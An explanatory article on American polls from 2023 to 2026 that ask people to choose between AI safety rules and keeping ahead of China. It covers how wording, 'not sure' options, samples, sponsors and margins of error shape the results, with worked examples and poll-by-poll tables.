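# Polls asking Americans to choose between AI safety rules and staying ahead of China, 2023 to 2026

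## What the survey questions ask and how to read the answers

Since 2023, American pollsters have asked the public to choose between safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and faster development that keeps the United States ahead of China. News organisations, universities, research centres, commercial firms and advocacy groups have written versions of the question. More followed after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems of the time. Politicians and campaigners quote the answers as evidence of what voters will accept. The answers differ a good deal from poll to poll, partly because pollsters word the question differently and choose different groups of people to ask.

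### The argument the polls test

Opponents of strict rules generally argue that requiring companies to test models and wait for approval delays their release. They say America's lead over China is so short that a modest delay could use it up, since Chinese developers do not answer to American regulators and would lose no time. They also argue that the country that gets ahead will decide how the world uses the technology.

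Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*, an article for the polling firm Change Research, names three people who have argued this way: President Donald Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, an investor who served as Trump's "AI czar". Each has a somewhat different rule in mind. Trump has targeted state laws. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on an executive order, he calls for one federal standard and warns that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made the last step of the argument at a hearing in September 2025, when he said that a Chinese victory risks "an order built on surveillance and coercion" (remarks printed in the committee's *AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*). He proposed a bill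 that would let companies ask for two-year waivers from federal rules.

Sacks objects most to federal approval of models before release, which he calls an "FDA for AI" after the agency that approves drugs. In June 2026 he estimated that America led China by six to nine months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. The next month, after the release of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, he wrote that America was "tying itself in knots", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that when the head of the AI company Anthropic called on the industry to slow down, Trump replied in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins".

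A poll cannot settle whether strict AI rules would make the United States fall behind China. A pollster who asks whether people want strict rules "even if" China takes the lead assumes that the rules would cause this, and measures only whether people would accept it. Respondents who expect well-made rules to cause little delay have no answer that fits their view. They will probably pick safety, and the pollster will count them among those willing to fall behind.

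### The parts of a forced-choice question

A forced-choice question offers two opposed positions and asks which one the respondent prefers. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes one that Gallup asked in 2025 and wrote with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with technological competition. One option was that the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if this means developing AI more slowly. This is the safety-first answer, which puts rules, testing, caution or a slower pace ahead of speed or a lead over rivals. The other option was to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if this means reducing those rules. This is the competition-first answer, which puts fast development or a lead over other countries ahead of rules. The stated cost is the drawback that the pollster attaches to the safety-first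 answer, in this case slower development. Gallup also attached a drawback to the competition-first answer, and it let people say they were unsure.

Pollsters word these questions differently. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that polls often on AI, says in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that it paired each option with its strongest objection. The pollster decides which objection is strongest, so the pairing can still favor one side. AIPI lists bioweapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and slower innovation among the risks and drawbacks its questions named, and slower innovation is by far the mildest of the four. In December 2025, Fox News asked respondents to choose between a careful approach that manages risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, according to the summary in its article *Voters say go slow on AI development*. As summarized, the question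 gives China as a reason to move fast but states no drawback to the careful approach, so respondents must work out any drawbacks for themselves.

How pollsters handle undecided people matters as much. Gallup and AIPI both report a separate share for them. Others press undecided people for an answer. AP-NORC (2026), the polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, does this when asking about Trump's job approval, following up with "If you had to choose". A pollster who offers no "not sure" option will get larger percentages on both sides than one who does, even if opinion is the same.

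These details appear in a poll's toplines, the published list of its exact questions and overall results. Articles about polls often reword the questions. Change Research surveyed voters in March 2025, and its *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* quotes the safety-first answer as strict rules "even if it slows innovation". A year later, Swartz described the downside in that survey as American companies becoming less competitive globally. Either the survey contained two such questions or Swartz's summary changed the downside.

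### Questions that name China and questions that do not

News reports tend to run together the answers to three kinds of question.

Some questions mention China. In April 2026, Change Research asked voters whether they would want stricter rules even if this meant potentially ceding the lead in AI to China. The Fox News question also mentions China, as does AIPI polling, reported by TIME, on whether the United States should race ahead without domestic regulation to compete with China. Only questions like these put the argument of Trump, Cruz and Sacks to the public directly. Even among these, a question that raises the prospect of losing the lead presents a harder tradeoff than one that mentions only a general wish to stay ahead.

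Other questions, including Gallup's and the March 2025 one that Change Research quoted, set safety against speed or innovation without naming a country. The competition-first answer in the March 2025 question mentioned "competitiveness", which may have made some respondents think of China and others of jobs or profits. Vigers and Lall present Gallup's forced choice alongside separate questions about global competition in AI and call the result notable in that context. But the forced choice, as they describe it, included no statement that slower development would put another country ahead, so it is easy to read too much into the answers.

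Importance ratings ask how important one goal is without setting it against another. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports how important people think it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, on a scale from extremely important to not at all important. In September 2026, AP-NORC asked people to rate several goals for the government one by one, including keeping AI under human control and competing with countries like China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The same person can call both goals extremely important, so comparing the ratings shows which goal has more support but not which one people would give up. Gallup and Change Research have each asked a forced choice and a separate question about American leadership in the same survey, so a writer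 who quotes only one of the two results can make the same respondents look either cautious and in favor of regulation or eager to compete.

### Whom the pollsters ask, and who pays

A probability sample is drawn at random from a list that covers nearly everyone in the population. Fox News's pollsters draw registered voters at random from a national voter file, then call them or text them a link. Pew Research Center recruits a standing panel at random and surveys its members repeatedly. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys. After the survey, the pollster weights their answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample resembles the population on traits such as age, race, education and past vote.

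Weighting can only correct for traits that the pollster measures. If the habits that lead people to join online panels also shape their view of AI, which seems quite possible, a sample can match the census on every listed trait and still give inaccurate results. In 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three probability-based panels and three opt-in providers, with nearly 30,000 interviews in all, and compared the answers with government statistics on subjects such as health, work and voting. Its conclusion is the title of its report, *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. Dutwin (2025), who helps to run NORC's probability panel and so has a commercial interest in the question, grants that opt-in estimates often come close to the benchmarks nationally, but finds them less stable for subgroups.

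AIPI, which uses opt-in panels, hired the polling firm YouGov in 2023 to repeat some of its questions word for word as a check, and the results were close. YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, so the comparison provides little evidence about errors that all such panels might share.

Pollsters also differ in the population they describe. Gallup, Pew Research Center, AP-NORC and CBS News report on all adults, including people who cannot or do not vote. Change Research and Fox News report on registered voters. AIPI's 2026 survey covers likely voters, the people a pollster expects to vote in the next election based on a model that may be wrong. The choice of population can change the result of a single survey. In Strength In Numbers' *Poll* (2026), a September survey on the midterm elections, the Democratic lead grew as the pollsters narrowed the group from registered voters to those certain to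 vote.

The polls differ in who funds and conducts them. The Associated Press and NORC fund AP-NORC's polls. Fox News employs a Democratic and a Republican firm together, CBS News works with YouGov, and Politico works with the firm Public First. Gallup ran its AI survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, while Pew Research Center and Change Research publish their own surveys. AIPI, which TIME describes as an advocate of a more cautious path, writes its own questionnaires and does not name its donors in its 2026 report.

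### One invented poll, worked through

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people a forced-choice question. Five hundred (50%) choose the safety-first answer, 250 (25%) choose the competition-first answer, and 250 (25%) say they are not sure.

The lead is the safety-first percentage minus the competition-first percentage, 50 − 25 = 25 points. The share of those who chose leaves out people who were unsure, so it is 500 of the 750 who picked a side, or 67%. A headline could correctly say "half of Americans" or "two in three" for the same poll. The 67% is useful for comparison with polls that offer no "not sure" option, but it assumes that undecided people would divide as the others did, which they may not.

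| What happens to the 250 unsure people | Safety-first | Competition-first | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay in as "not sure" | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| They divide as the others did | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
| They divide evenly | 62.5% | 37.5% | 25 points |
| All choose competition | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| All choose safety | 75% | 25% | 50 points |

The margin of error is the range around a percentage within which chance in sampling would usually place the true figure. "Usually" means 95 times in 100, as Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains. For a simple random sample of n people and a proportion p, the margin is

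1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / (n − 1)).

With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000 this gives 3.1 points, so the invented 50% stands for something between about 47% and 53%.

The lead has a wider margin, because a person who moves from one answer to the other changes it by two steps. Many journalists simply double the poll's margin, which would give 6.2 points here. Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, shows that doubling overstates the margin when many people choose neither side, and gives the exact formula, with p₁ and p₂ for the two answers:

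1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / (n − 1)).

For 50% and 25% the result is 5.1 points. The true lead probably lies between 20 and 30.

Real polls are less precise than these formulas suggest because weighting adds variation. AP-NORC's September 2026 poll interviewed 2,140 adults. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 2.1 points, but AP-NORC reports 2.9, about what a simple random sample of 1,140 would give. Smaller groups have wider margins, such as 4.7 points for the 669 Republicans in that poll and 6.6 for the 405 independents.

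### What the margin leaves out, and how to compare two polls

The margin of error covers only chance in sampling. It doesn't account for slanted questions, untruthful answers, wrong guesses about who will vote, or the possibility that people who refuse to take part think differently from those who agree. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose a wider "total" margin that would include such errors. For opt-in panels even the ordinary margin is doubtful, because nobody knows each person's chance of ending up in the sample. Langer (2026) reminded a conference of the American Association for Public Opinion Research that the association itself calls reporting a margin for such panels "misleading". AIPI and CBS News still report one, which is at best a rough guide to sampling noise.

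The margin of error for the difference between two separate polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. If the invented poll and a repeat of it each have a margin of 3.1 points, the margin of the difference is √(3.1² + 3.1²), or about 4.4 points. A rise in the safety-first answer from 50% to 54% could therefore be chance, while a rise to 56% would be hard to explain by chance. The same rule works for leads if each margin is the margin of the lead. With margins of 5.1 points, the margin of the difference is √(5.1² + 5.1²), or about 7.2 points, so a fall in the lead from 25 to 18 points would not establish that opinion had moved.

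The rule applies to two independent samples of the same population who answer the same question. If one pollster asks adults about slower innovation and another asks likely voters about a Chinese lead, their results may differ by far more than the rule allows even if no one has changed their mind, since wording alone can change the answers. Even with identical questions, chance will make about one poll in twenty miss the true figure by more than its margin of error. Pew Research Center therefore advises readers to look for a change that appears in several polls before believing it.

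## 2023 and 2024: the first questions about slowing down and about China

Pollsters had asked Americans about AI and China as early as June 2018, when YouGov ran a survey for the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then at the University of Oxford, that included a section on an AI arms race between the United States and China. Polls on AI became frequent only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For the first year or so after that, questions that asked people to choose between caution and speed generally didn't mention China.

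### Caution against speed, with no rival named

Change Research asked one of the earliest of these questions in February 2023, when it had 1,326 voters choose which of two statements they agreed with more. The first was that Congress should write rules for the safe use of AI that protect jobs and national security and prevent fraud. The second was that Congress should let entrepreneurs build the technology safely and not hold back products that could save lives and strengthen the economy. Riddle (2023), in *Voter Opinion on AI's Impact on the Future of Work*, reports that 66% chose the first, 18% chose the second, and 16% were unsure. Both statements promise safe AI, so respondents were largely choosing whether Congress or entrepreneurs should provide it. The party split fits that reading, with Democrats choosing the first statement by 82% to 8% and Republicans by only 51% to 27%.

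A month later the progressive group Data for Progress ran a message test, in which a pollster shows respondents an argument for each side and asks which they agree with. *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI* (Kacholia) reports that 56% wanted the United States to slow AI progress even if that meant sacrificing short-term growth and international competitiveness. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research project AI Impacts updated until January 2024, gives 35% for the opposing message and a sample of 1,194 likely voters. Republicans (58%) were slightly more willing than Democrats (52%) to accept the sacrifice, though chance could produce a difference of that size. "International competitiveness" may have made some people think of China, but the published summary doesn't mention any country.

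Few of these voters could have had a settled opinion. Kacholia reports that 55% had heard nothing at all about ChatGPT, and that Data for Progress described the tool and its possible effects on various industries early in the survey, so many were reacting to what they had just read.

In late April and early May 2023, Change Research asked 1,208 registered voters a similar question for the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of the largest technology companies. The group's *Nationwide Survey* (2023) prints both options. The first was that Congress should act quickly on rules that protect privacy, fairness and safety, which would bring "maximum benefit to society with minimal risks". The second was that regulation would stifle innovation and put the United States "at a competitive disadvantage". Voters chose the first by 54% to 15%, with 31% not sure. That 39-point lead is almost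 twice the one Data for Progress had found, although both questions mentioned competitiveness. People who chose caution in the Data for Progress poll had to accept a loss of competitiveness, while the Change Research question offered them safety and maximum benefit together and mentioned the loss only as a claim made by the other side.

### The AI Policy Institute's first polls

AIPI introduced itself in August 2023 with a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters, conducted from 18 to 21 July. Its press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, reports that 72% prefer slowing AI down and 8% prefer speeding it up. Those figures seem to come from two different questions, both in the list kept by AI Impacts. One found 72% for slowing development and deployment and 12% for speeding them up. The other, asked after brief arguments for each side, found 82% for going "slowly and deliberately"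 and 8% for speeding up. The mix-up changes little, since the slower option led by at least 60 points on both questions.

Two more questions in the survey are worth setting beside these, because the same people answered all four.

| What the July 2023 question offered | For | Against | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going "slowly and deliberately" rather than speeding up | 82% | 8% | 74 points |
| Slowing development and deployment rather than quickening them | 72% | 12% | 60 points |
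| Agreeing that it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly | 62% | 26% | 36 points |
| A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% | 24 points |

The first question mentions no downside to deliberation, and 82% support it. About half support a law that stops research. A campaigner who quotes the 82% as support for a pause overstates that support by 33 points.

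None of the July questions that AI Impacts lists mentions China, although the list shortens the questions and leaves out the arguments that went with them. AIPI's September 2023 survey, which YouGov conducted among 1,118 voters, did ask about China. It found that 73% wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing and 9% wanted to let it continue. AIPI's press release, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, quotes its director, Daniel Colson, as saying that voters are concerned about AI advancement "but not about the U.S falling behind China". None of the findings in the release measures worry about falling behind. If anything, the large majority for restricting access suggests that voters did care how fast China advances.

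The toplines of a later AIPI poll of 1,053 people give the full wording of a question about a cloud restriction. They are dated 3 May without a year, probably 2024, since AIPI weighted the sample to the 2020 election and did not exist in May 2023. AIPI told respondents that supporters call the restriction the right next step after export controls on chips, while detractors expect it to speed up Chinese chip manufacturing and harm a business relationship. Respondents favored the restriction by 61% to 10%. Both arguments concern how to handle China and neither mentions AI safety, so the result doesn't show whether voters would trade speed for safety. The same poll raised safety in a question about banning exports of powerful models to China and other potential adversaries. Supporters of the ban warned that terrorists could use American models in cyber and biological attacks, while detractors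 feared for American innovation. Respondents favored the ban by 64% to 13%, and AIPI (2025) asked the question again the following January. But the question was about who may have the models, not how fast American companies should develop them.

In the September 2023 survey, respondents also chose between caution and benefits, again with no mention of a rival. AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 71% thought the potential risks outweighed the benefits and wanted to "err on the side of caution", while 29% thought too much caution would reduce the chance of getting the benefits. In a poll of 1,222 people on 13 December 2023, AIPI found that 64% favored testing requirements for the most powerful models, like those in the European Union's AI Act, which the institute summarized as "prioritizing safety over speed". In the same poll, 73% agreed that the United States,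 as a leader in technology, should be a leader in setting the rules for AI. Trump and Cruz present rules as a threat to American leadership, but most respondents here accepted setting rules as a form of leadership. However, they were only responding to a statement, and people tend to agree with statements when they are given no opposing argument.

### What a middle option does to the majority

The share of Americans who say they want AI to go slower depends heavily on the answers available to them. In AIPI's May 2024 poll, 83% said AI progress should "be going slower" and 17% said it should "be going faster". AIPI reported no "not sure" share for that question. On another question in the same poll, people could say they were unsure whether it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 50% agreed, 33% disagreed and 17% were unsure. That statement is also stronger,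 so the option to be unsure accounts for only part of the drop from 83% to 50%.

Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) describes a January 2024 survey that placed people on a scale from speeding AI up, because it will improve lives and make economies richer, to slowing it down, because of safety risks. It found that 47% leaned toward slowing down, 24% leaned toward speeding up, and 29% took neither side. A March 2023 poll by the research firm Public First explicitly offered a third option, continuing at about the same pace. This was the most common choice, at 39%, while 33% wanted to slow AI development and 11% wanted to accelerate it, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023). In every version, more people want AI to slow down than to speed up, but those who want it to slow down are a majority only when the poll doesn't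 offer the current pace as an option.

Support for slowing down AI also depends on whether a poll mentions counter-arguments. The clearest evidence comes from polls on a proposed pause. In March 2023, more than a thousand technology leaders and researchers signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. YouGov's first poll on the idea gave respondents a message in favor, and 69% supported the pause while 13% opposed it, according to AI Impacts. Later YouGov versions found between 56% and 61% in support. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, asked 2,444 adults a reworded version of the question for the think tank Rethink Priorities. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed, where one YouGov version had given the number, and added that other technology leaders disagreed. They made these changes to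 reduce demand effects, the tendency of respondents to give the answer they think the researcher wants. Support was 51% and opposition 25%, with 20% neutral. The neutral option probably lowered support as well.

AI Impacts warns that Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities may have agendas, as AIPI does, and may decide whether to release a survey after seeing the results. If they do, the polls published in 2023 would lean toward caution about AI even if every question were fair.

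### The survey that asked the same voters twice

America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) prints four questions from a survey of 2,000 registered voters, interviewed online from 11 to 14 May 2024. Gingrich360, former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich's company, worked on the survey with the Republican polling firm McLaughlin & Associates. The stated margin of error was 2.2 points.

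The first question was whether people prefer policies that allow Americans to develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies "that put limits on its development". Respondents preferred limits by 66% to 19%, with 15% unsure.

The second question began with a warning that slower AI development in the United States could give China and its Communist Party the world lead in the technology. When asked which was the greater risk to the safety of the American people, 43% of respondents chose China becoming the world leader, 36% chose rapid development of AI in the United States, and 22% did not know.

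The third asked how much people trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements limiting AI, and 74% had no trust in it.

The fourth question repeated the first, with the word "Now" added at the start. Support for limits fell to 50%, and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%. The lead for limits shrank from 47 points to 17. Among respondents who chose one of the two answers, the share choosing limits fell from 78% to 60%.

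| Group | Limits against speed, first time | Limits against speed, second time | Fall in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All registered voters | 66% to 19% | 50% to 33% | 30 points |
| Republicans | 66% to 19% | 50% to 35% | 32 points |
| Democrats | 64% to 24% | 50% to 36% | 26 points |
| Independents | 67% to 14% | 51% to 26% | 28 points |
| Baby boomers and older | 73% to 14% | 52% to 30% | 37 points |
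| Generation X | 65% to 16% | 46% to 36% | 39 points |
| Millennials | 60% to 25% | 50% to 33% | 18 points |
| Generation Z | 55% to 34% | 53% to 35% | 3 points |

How far people's opinions moved depended heavily on age but little on party. Voters over about 45, who had been the most cautious, moved most, and the youngest hardly moved. Generation Z was the only age group to call rapid American development the greater risk (53%, against 23% for a Chinese lead). The sample included at most about 300 of them, so each of their percentages has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, but the difference between them and older voters is much too large to be due to chance.

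In the before-and-after design, the same people answered both times, so the change cannot come from a different mix of respondents, as it might between two separate polls. Something in the interview changed people's answers, because support for limits fell by 16 points, while even two independent samples with this margin of error would rarely differ by more than about 3 points if opinion were the same.

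It is harder to say what caused the 30-point change. Between the two answers, respondents had read a one-sided warning about slowing down, weighed two risks and considered whether China keeps its word. Any of these could have changed their answers, and so could the repetition itself. People who get the same question again, introduced by "Now", may well conclude that the pollster expects them to reconsider. To separate these effects, the pollster would have had to ask a random half of the sample the question twice with something unrelated in between. Without such a control group, the 30 points are the combined effect of the China questions and of being asked again.

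The survey may also understate the effect of the China argument. Some people dislike contradicting themselves within a few minutes and will stand by an answer they would not have given if first asked after hearing the argument. Others had presumably taken China into account when they answered the first question. But the survey may overstate the effect because respondents heard no reply to the warning, such as that well-made rules need not end the American lead, or that China might steal whatever American companies rush to build. Voters who followed the debate outside the survey would hear both the warning and the replies. Nobody interviewed the respondents again a week later, so the survey cannot show whether the change lasted.

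The report states that 14% of Americans "changed their opinion" in favor of rapid development, but this is the net movement. At least 14% must have switched to rapid development, and some may have switched away from it, but the published totals don't show how many. In its summary, America's New Majority Project is more careful, concluding that the threat of a Chinese lead "can soften support for restrictions" while rapid development remains a minority position. The results support this conclusion. They also show that some respondents who considered a Chinese lead the greater risk still did not choose rapid development, since 43% of all respondents had called it the greater risk and only 33% then chose to develop AI as quickly as possible.

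### A question that put the Chinese lead into the safety answer

The last question in that survey did not include the claim that limits would give China the lead. In a Public First poll the same month, the safety-first answer included that claim and lost.

The firm surveyed more than 2,000 American adults in partnership with the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose director, Daniel Castro, wants the United States to stay at the frontier of AI. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) gives the two positions offered. The United States should either "seek to stay at the technological frontier", developing new systems rapidly so that it has the most powerful in the world, or develop them responsibly, "even if this means" a slower pace and "letting other countries like China take the lead". Staying at the frontier won by 43% to 35%, which leaves about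 22% who did not know. By Franklin's formula, the margin of error on that 8-point gap would be about 4 points for a simple random sample of 2,000. Weighting would widen the margin somewhat, but the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

The wording favors the competition-first answer in two ways. The safety-first answer comes with a serious downside that is presented as certain, whereas McLaughlin had said only that slowing down "could" lead to a Chinese lead. The competition-first answer offers the world's most powerful systems with no downside, and the question doesn't mention any accident, misuse or loss of control that might follow from building them fast.

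Dupont and colleagues asked the question to find out how firmly people hold their general support for rules. The same respondents had backed many rules when no trade-off was mentioned. For example, 64% wanted AI companies to be legally liable for harm, and 60% wanted them to disclose details such as their training data and safety testing. Only about a third would still put responsible development first if it let China get ahead. Answers did not split neatly by party. Older, wealthier, better-educated and more right-wing people were slightly more likely to choose staying at the frontier, but about a third of people in those groups also chose responsible development.

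Public First then asked people to explain their choice in a sentence or two. In the published comments, people on the frontier side mostly said it would be dangerous to let China or other countries get ahead. Those on the other side gave more varied reasons, including ethics, badly made products, deepfakes and films about killer robots. But one Republican man aged 55 to 64 weighed the two risks against each other. He saw China as a threat but thought that "we can deal with China better than the threat of AI amok".

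Castro (2024), in *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse*, described the public as divided and told policymakers they would have to build support for staying in the AI race. The description is fair, though the poll results would have supported a stronger claim.

### AIPI names China, June and July 2024

AIPI released its late June 2024 poll of 1,040 people through TIME. The poll had a margin of error of 3.4 points, and two of its questions asked respondents to choose between safety and the AI race.

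In the first poll, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving forward "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". The careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. The safety-first answer was therefore also about national security, and someone whose main worry is China could easily choose it. The competition-first answer was about being first, with no mention of a rival. The agreement between the parties is striking, but it doesn't show that Americans would accept being second. It shows that they do not want to arm their enemies, which hardly anyone in the debate over regulation proposes.

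The second choice did name China. Half (50%) thought the United States should use its advantage in AI to stop every country, itself included, from building a powerful system, through "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements". Only 23% thought it should build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. Among those who chose one of the two, 68% picked safety. But the safety option assumed that the United States was ahead and could stop everyone else. This is nearly the reverse of Public First's wording, in which choosing safety meant that China would pass the United States. TIME took the poll to show that voters are skeptical of the argument for racing ahead to compete with China. Few respondents did favor racing, but the poll had offered them a way to stop China without it.

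Colson told TIME that people do not see stopping AI as an option, distrust giving industry "free rein", and "overwhelmingly" want a third path of development with guardrails when a pollster presents one. This accurately describes the poll answers, but the two sides disagree about whether such a path exists.

A simpler poll question in July 2024 asked whether Trump, in a second term, should prioritize keeping the United States ahead of China on AI or keeping Americans safe from AI. Robertson (2024), in *What voters want on AI from Trump*, the 24 July edition of Politico's newsletter *Digital Future Daily*, reports the results of the online poll of nearly 1,000 people, taken the week before. He calls the pollster the "Artificial Intelligence Polling Institute", evidently a mistake for AIPI. Safety led by 15 points, and 48% of both Trump voters and Biden voters chose it. Robertson gives no total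 for the China answer, but it would be about a third if about 48% of all respondents chose safety.

This question stated no downside to either option and offered no way to have both. The lead was 12 points smaller than in June, when the question included a promise that safety rules would also hold back other countries. Chance alone should not make the lead differ by much more than 7 points between two AIPI samples of about 1,000, so the wording probably accounts for most of the gap.

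Voters still cared about China. In another July question, they chose between secure models, which would keep advanced AI from China, and less secure ones that might protect free speech, a concern of Trump's running mate JD Vance. Respondents favored keeping AI from China by 43 points. Asked in the same poll about regulation in general, 29% wanted it as strict as possible, 38% wanted to remove barriers but add rules to keep AI safe, 4% wanted to remove every regulation, and 29% were not sure.

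A poll from the same month found that voters were less concerned about China than about some other AI risks. Fathom (2024), a nonprofit that works on how society adapts to AI, surveyed 1,515 registered voters from 1 to 5 July with a Democratic and a Republican pollster. It found that 65% were concerned about the United States losing the AI race to China, including 30% of all voters who were very concerned. Misinformation and deepfakes concerned 85% (54% very), and AI making decisions without human oversight concerned 82% (51% very). Fathom notes that the race with China ranks below other priorities, as in the AIPI poll that TIME reported, but that concern is still high for a foreign policy issue. Voters rated each worry separately, as in an importance rating, and did not have to choose between them.

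### Results at the end of 2024

In the forced-choice questions that did not mention a rival, the safety-first answer's lead ranged from 21 points in the Data for Progress test to 74 points in AIPI's first survey. Its lead was smaller in the questions that mentioned China, and in one of them it had no lead.

| Poll in 2024 | How China came in | Safety-first | Competition-first | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
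| McLaughlin, May, first answer | Not mentioned | 66% | 19% | 47 points |
| McLaughlin, May, second answer | In the questions just before | 50% | 33% | 17 points |
| Public First, May | China takes the lead if safety comes first | 35% | 43% | −8 points |
| AIPI, June | Outpacing China is the aim of the fast option | 50% | 23% | 27 points |
| AIPI, July | Staying ahead of China is the other priority | 48% of each candidate's voters | About a third | 15 points |

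The two ranges overlap. AIPI's June lead is larger than the one Data for Progress found in 2023 without naming any country. Only the McLaughlin survey asked the same people before and after bringing up China, and it had no control group. Still, its results agree with those of the separate polls. The largest safety-first share in any of these China questions was 50%, well below the 72% and 82% that AIPI had been publicizing since 2023. The one pollster who told people that choosing safety would let China take the lead found that fewer of them chose safety than the alternative.

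## January to March 2025: polls before and after DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, shares in American technology companies fell sharply after reports that a Chinese company had caught up with the American leaders for only about $6 million. Issues & Insights' *A ‘Sputnik Moment’?* (2025) quotes a headline about a $1 trillion crash and compares the shock to the American panic about falling behind in space after the Soviet Union launched a satellite in 1957. The $6 million figure was misleading. CSET's *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from a research centre at Georgetown University, puts DeepSeek's total spending closer to $1 billion once its stock of chips and earlier research are included. DeepSeek's chat program became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey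 Finds*.

R1 seemed to strengthen the case that Trump, Cruz and Sacks make against strict rules, because it suggested America's lead was smaller than most people assumed. If Americans had favored safety rules in 2023 and 2024 because they thought the US was comfortably ahead, support for those rules should have dropped in the weeks after R1's release.

### AIPI's poll of 19 to 21 January

The best baseline is a poll of 1,228 people that AIPI ran online from 19 to 21 January for Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Its margin of error was 3.5 points. DeepSeek released R1 on the second day of the poll, but hardly any respondents can have known about it, since most voters had still not heard of DeepSeek in mid-February.

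The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* give the full wording. Three of the questions paired up three approaches to regulation:

- Under "safety mandates", companies would have to put safety and security measures in place for their most advanced models. They could release a model only after a government oversight board certified that they had accounted for extreme risks such as bioweapons and cyberattacks.
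- Under "no regulation", companies that make models would face no additional rules, and users would be responsible for any illegal use.
- Under a "ban", building AI systems larger than the existing ones would be illegal until further research had proved them safe.

| Choice offered in January 2025 | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety mandates or no regulation | 73% to 7% | 20% |
| A ban or no regulation | 48% to 18% | 34% |
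| Safety mandates or a ban | 58% to 20% | 22% |

In the poll, 74% of both Democrats and Republicans chose mandates over no regulation, while 47% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans chose a ban over no regulation. The AI Policy Institute had tested nearly the same mandates in 2024. Its *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports that 80% preferred them when presented with four approaches.

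None of these three questions mentions China or any downside of the mandates or the ban, such as slower development or an advantage for a rival, so the 73% is weak evidence of what people would give up for safety. The 48% does not support the conclusion in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* that the public would rather halt AI development entirely than let it go unchecked. The ban in the question was temporary and applied only to systems larger than those that already existed, and a third of respondents could not choose.

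In another question in the same poll, which did name China, AIPI asked which of two kinds of policy people preferred for keeping the American lead in AI. Export controls and security requirements that restrict China's ability to develop powerful AI quickly got 45%. Subsidies and limits on regulation that increase America's own ability got 25%, and 30% were not sure. Both options aim at staying ahead of China, so the result doesn't show whether people would accept a smaller lead for the sake of safety. It does bear on the claim that lighter rules are the way to stay ahead, since only a quarter of respondents, and 27% of Republicans, chose the option that included limits on regulation. But that option also included subsidies, and some people who would welcome lighter rules may have rejected it because they dislike public spending on companies.

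AIPI also asked about cybersecurity requirements for AI companies, giving respondents an argument for each side. Supporters said the requirements would protect AI systems from adversaries like China, and opponents said they were burdensome and would deter innovation. Respondents sided with the supporters by 64% to 15%. In this question China was a reason to regulate AI companies, so people who became more afraid of China after DeepSeek might well have become more favorable to some rules.

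### Worry about China after the fall in shares

The polling firm TIPP interviewed 1,478 adults online from 29 to 31 January for the opinion site Issues & Insights. Sixty percent were very or somewhat concerned that China could surpass the United States in AI development, and 28% were not. Republicans were more concerned (68%) than Democrats (58%) or independents (55%). Asked whether the government should invest more in AI to stay competitive with China, 54% said yes and 30% said no.

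Issues & Insights presents the results as a response to DeepSeek, but TIPP published no earlier reading. The closest comparison is Fathom's July 2024 poll, in which 65% of registered voters were concerned about losing the race to China and 30% were very concerned. TIPP's figures six months later were 60% and 28%. The two pollsters used different wording and sampled different populations, so the small drop isn't meaningful, but the figures show no sign of a surge in worry either. Most of the concern about China that TIPP measured probably predated R1's release.

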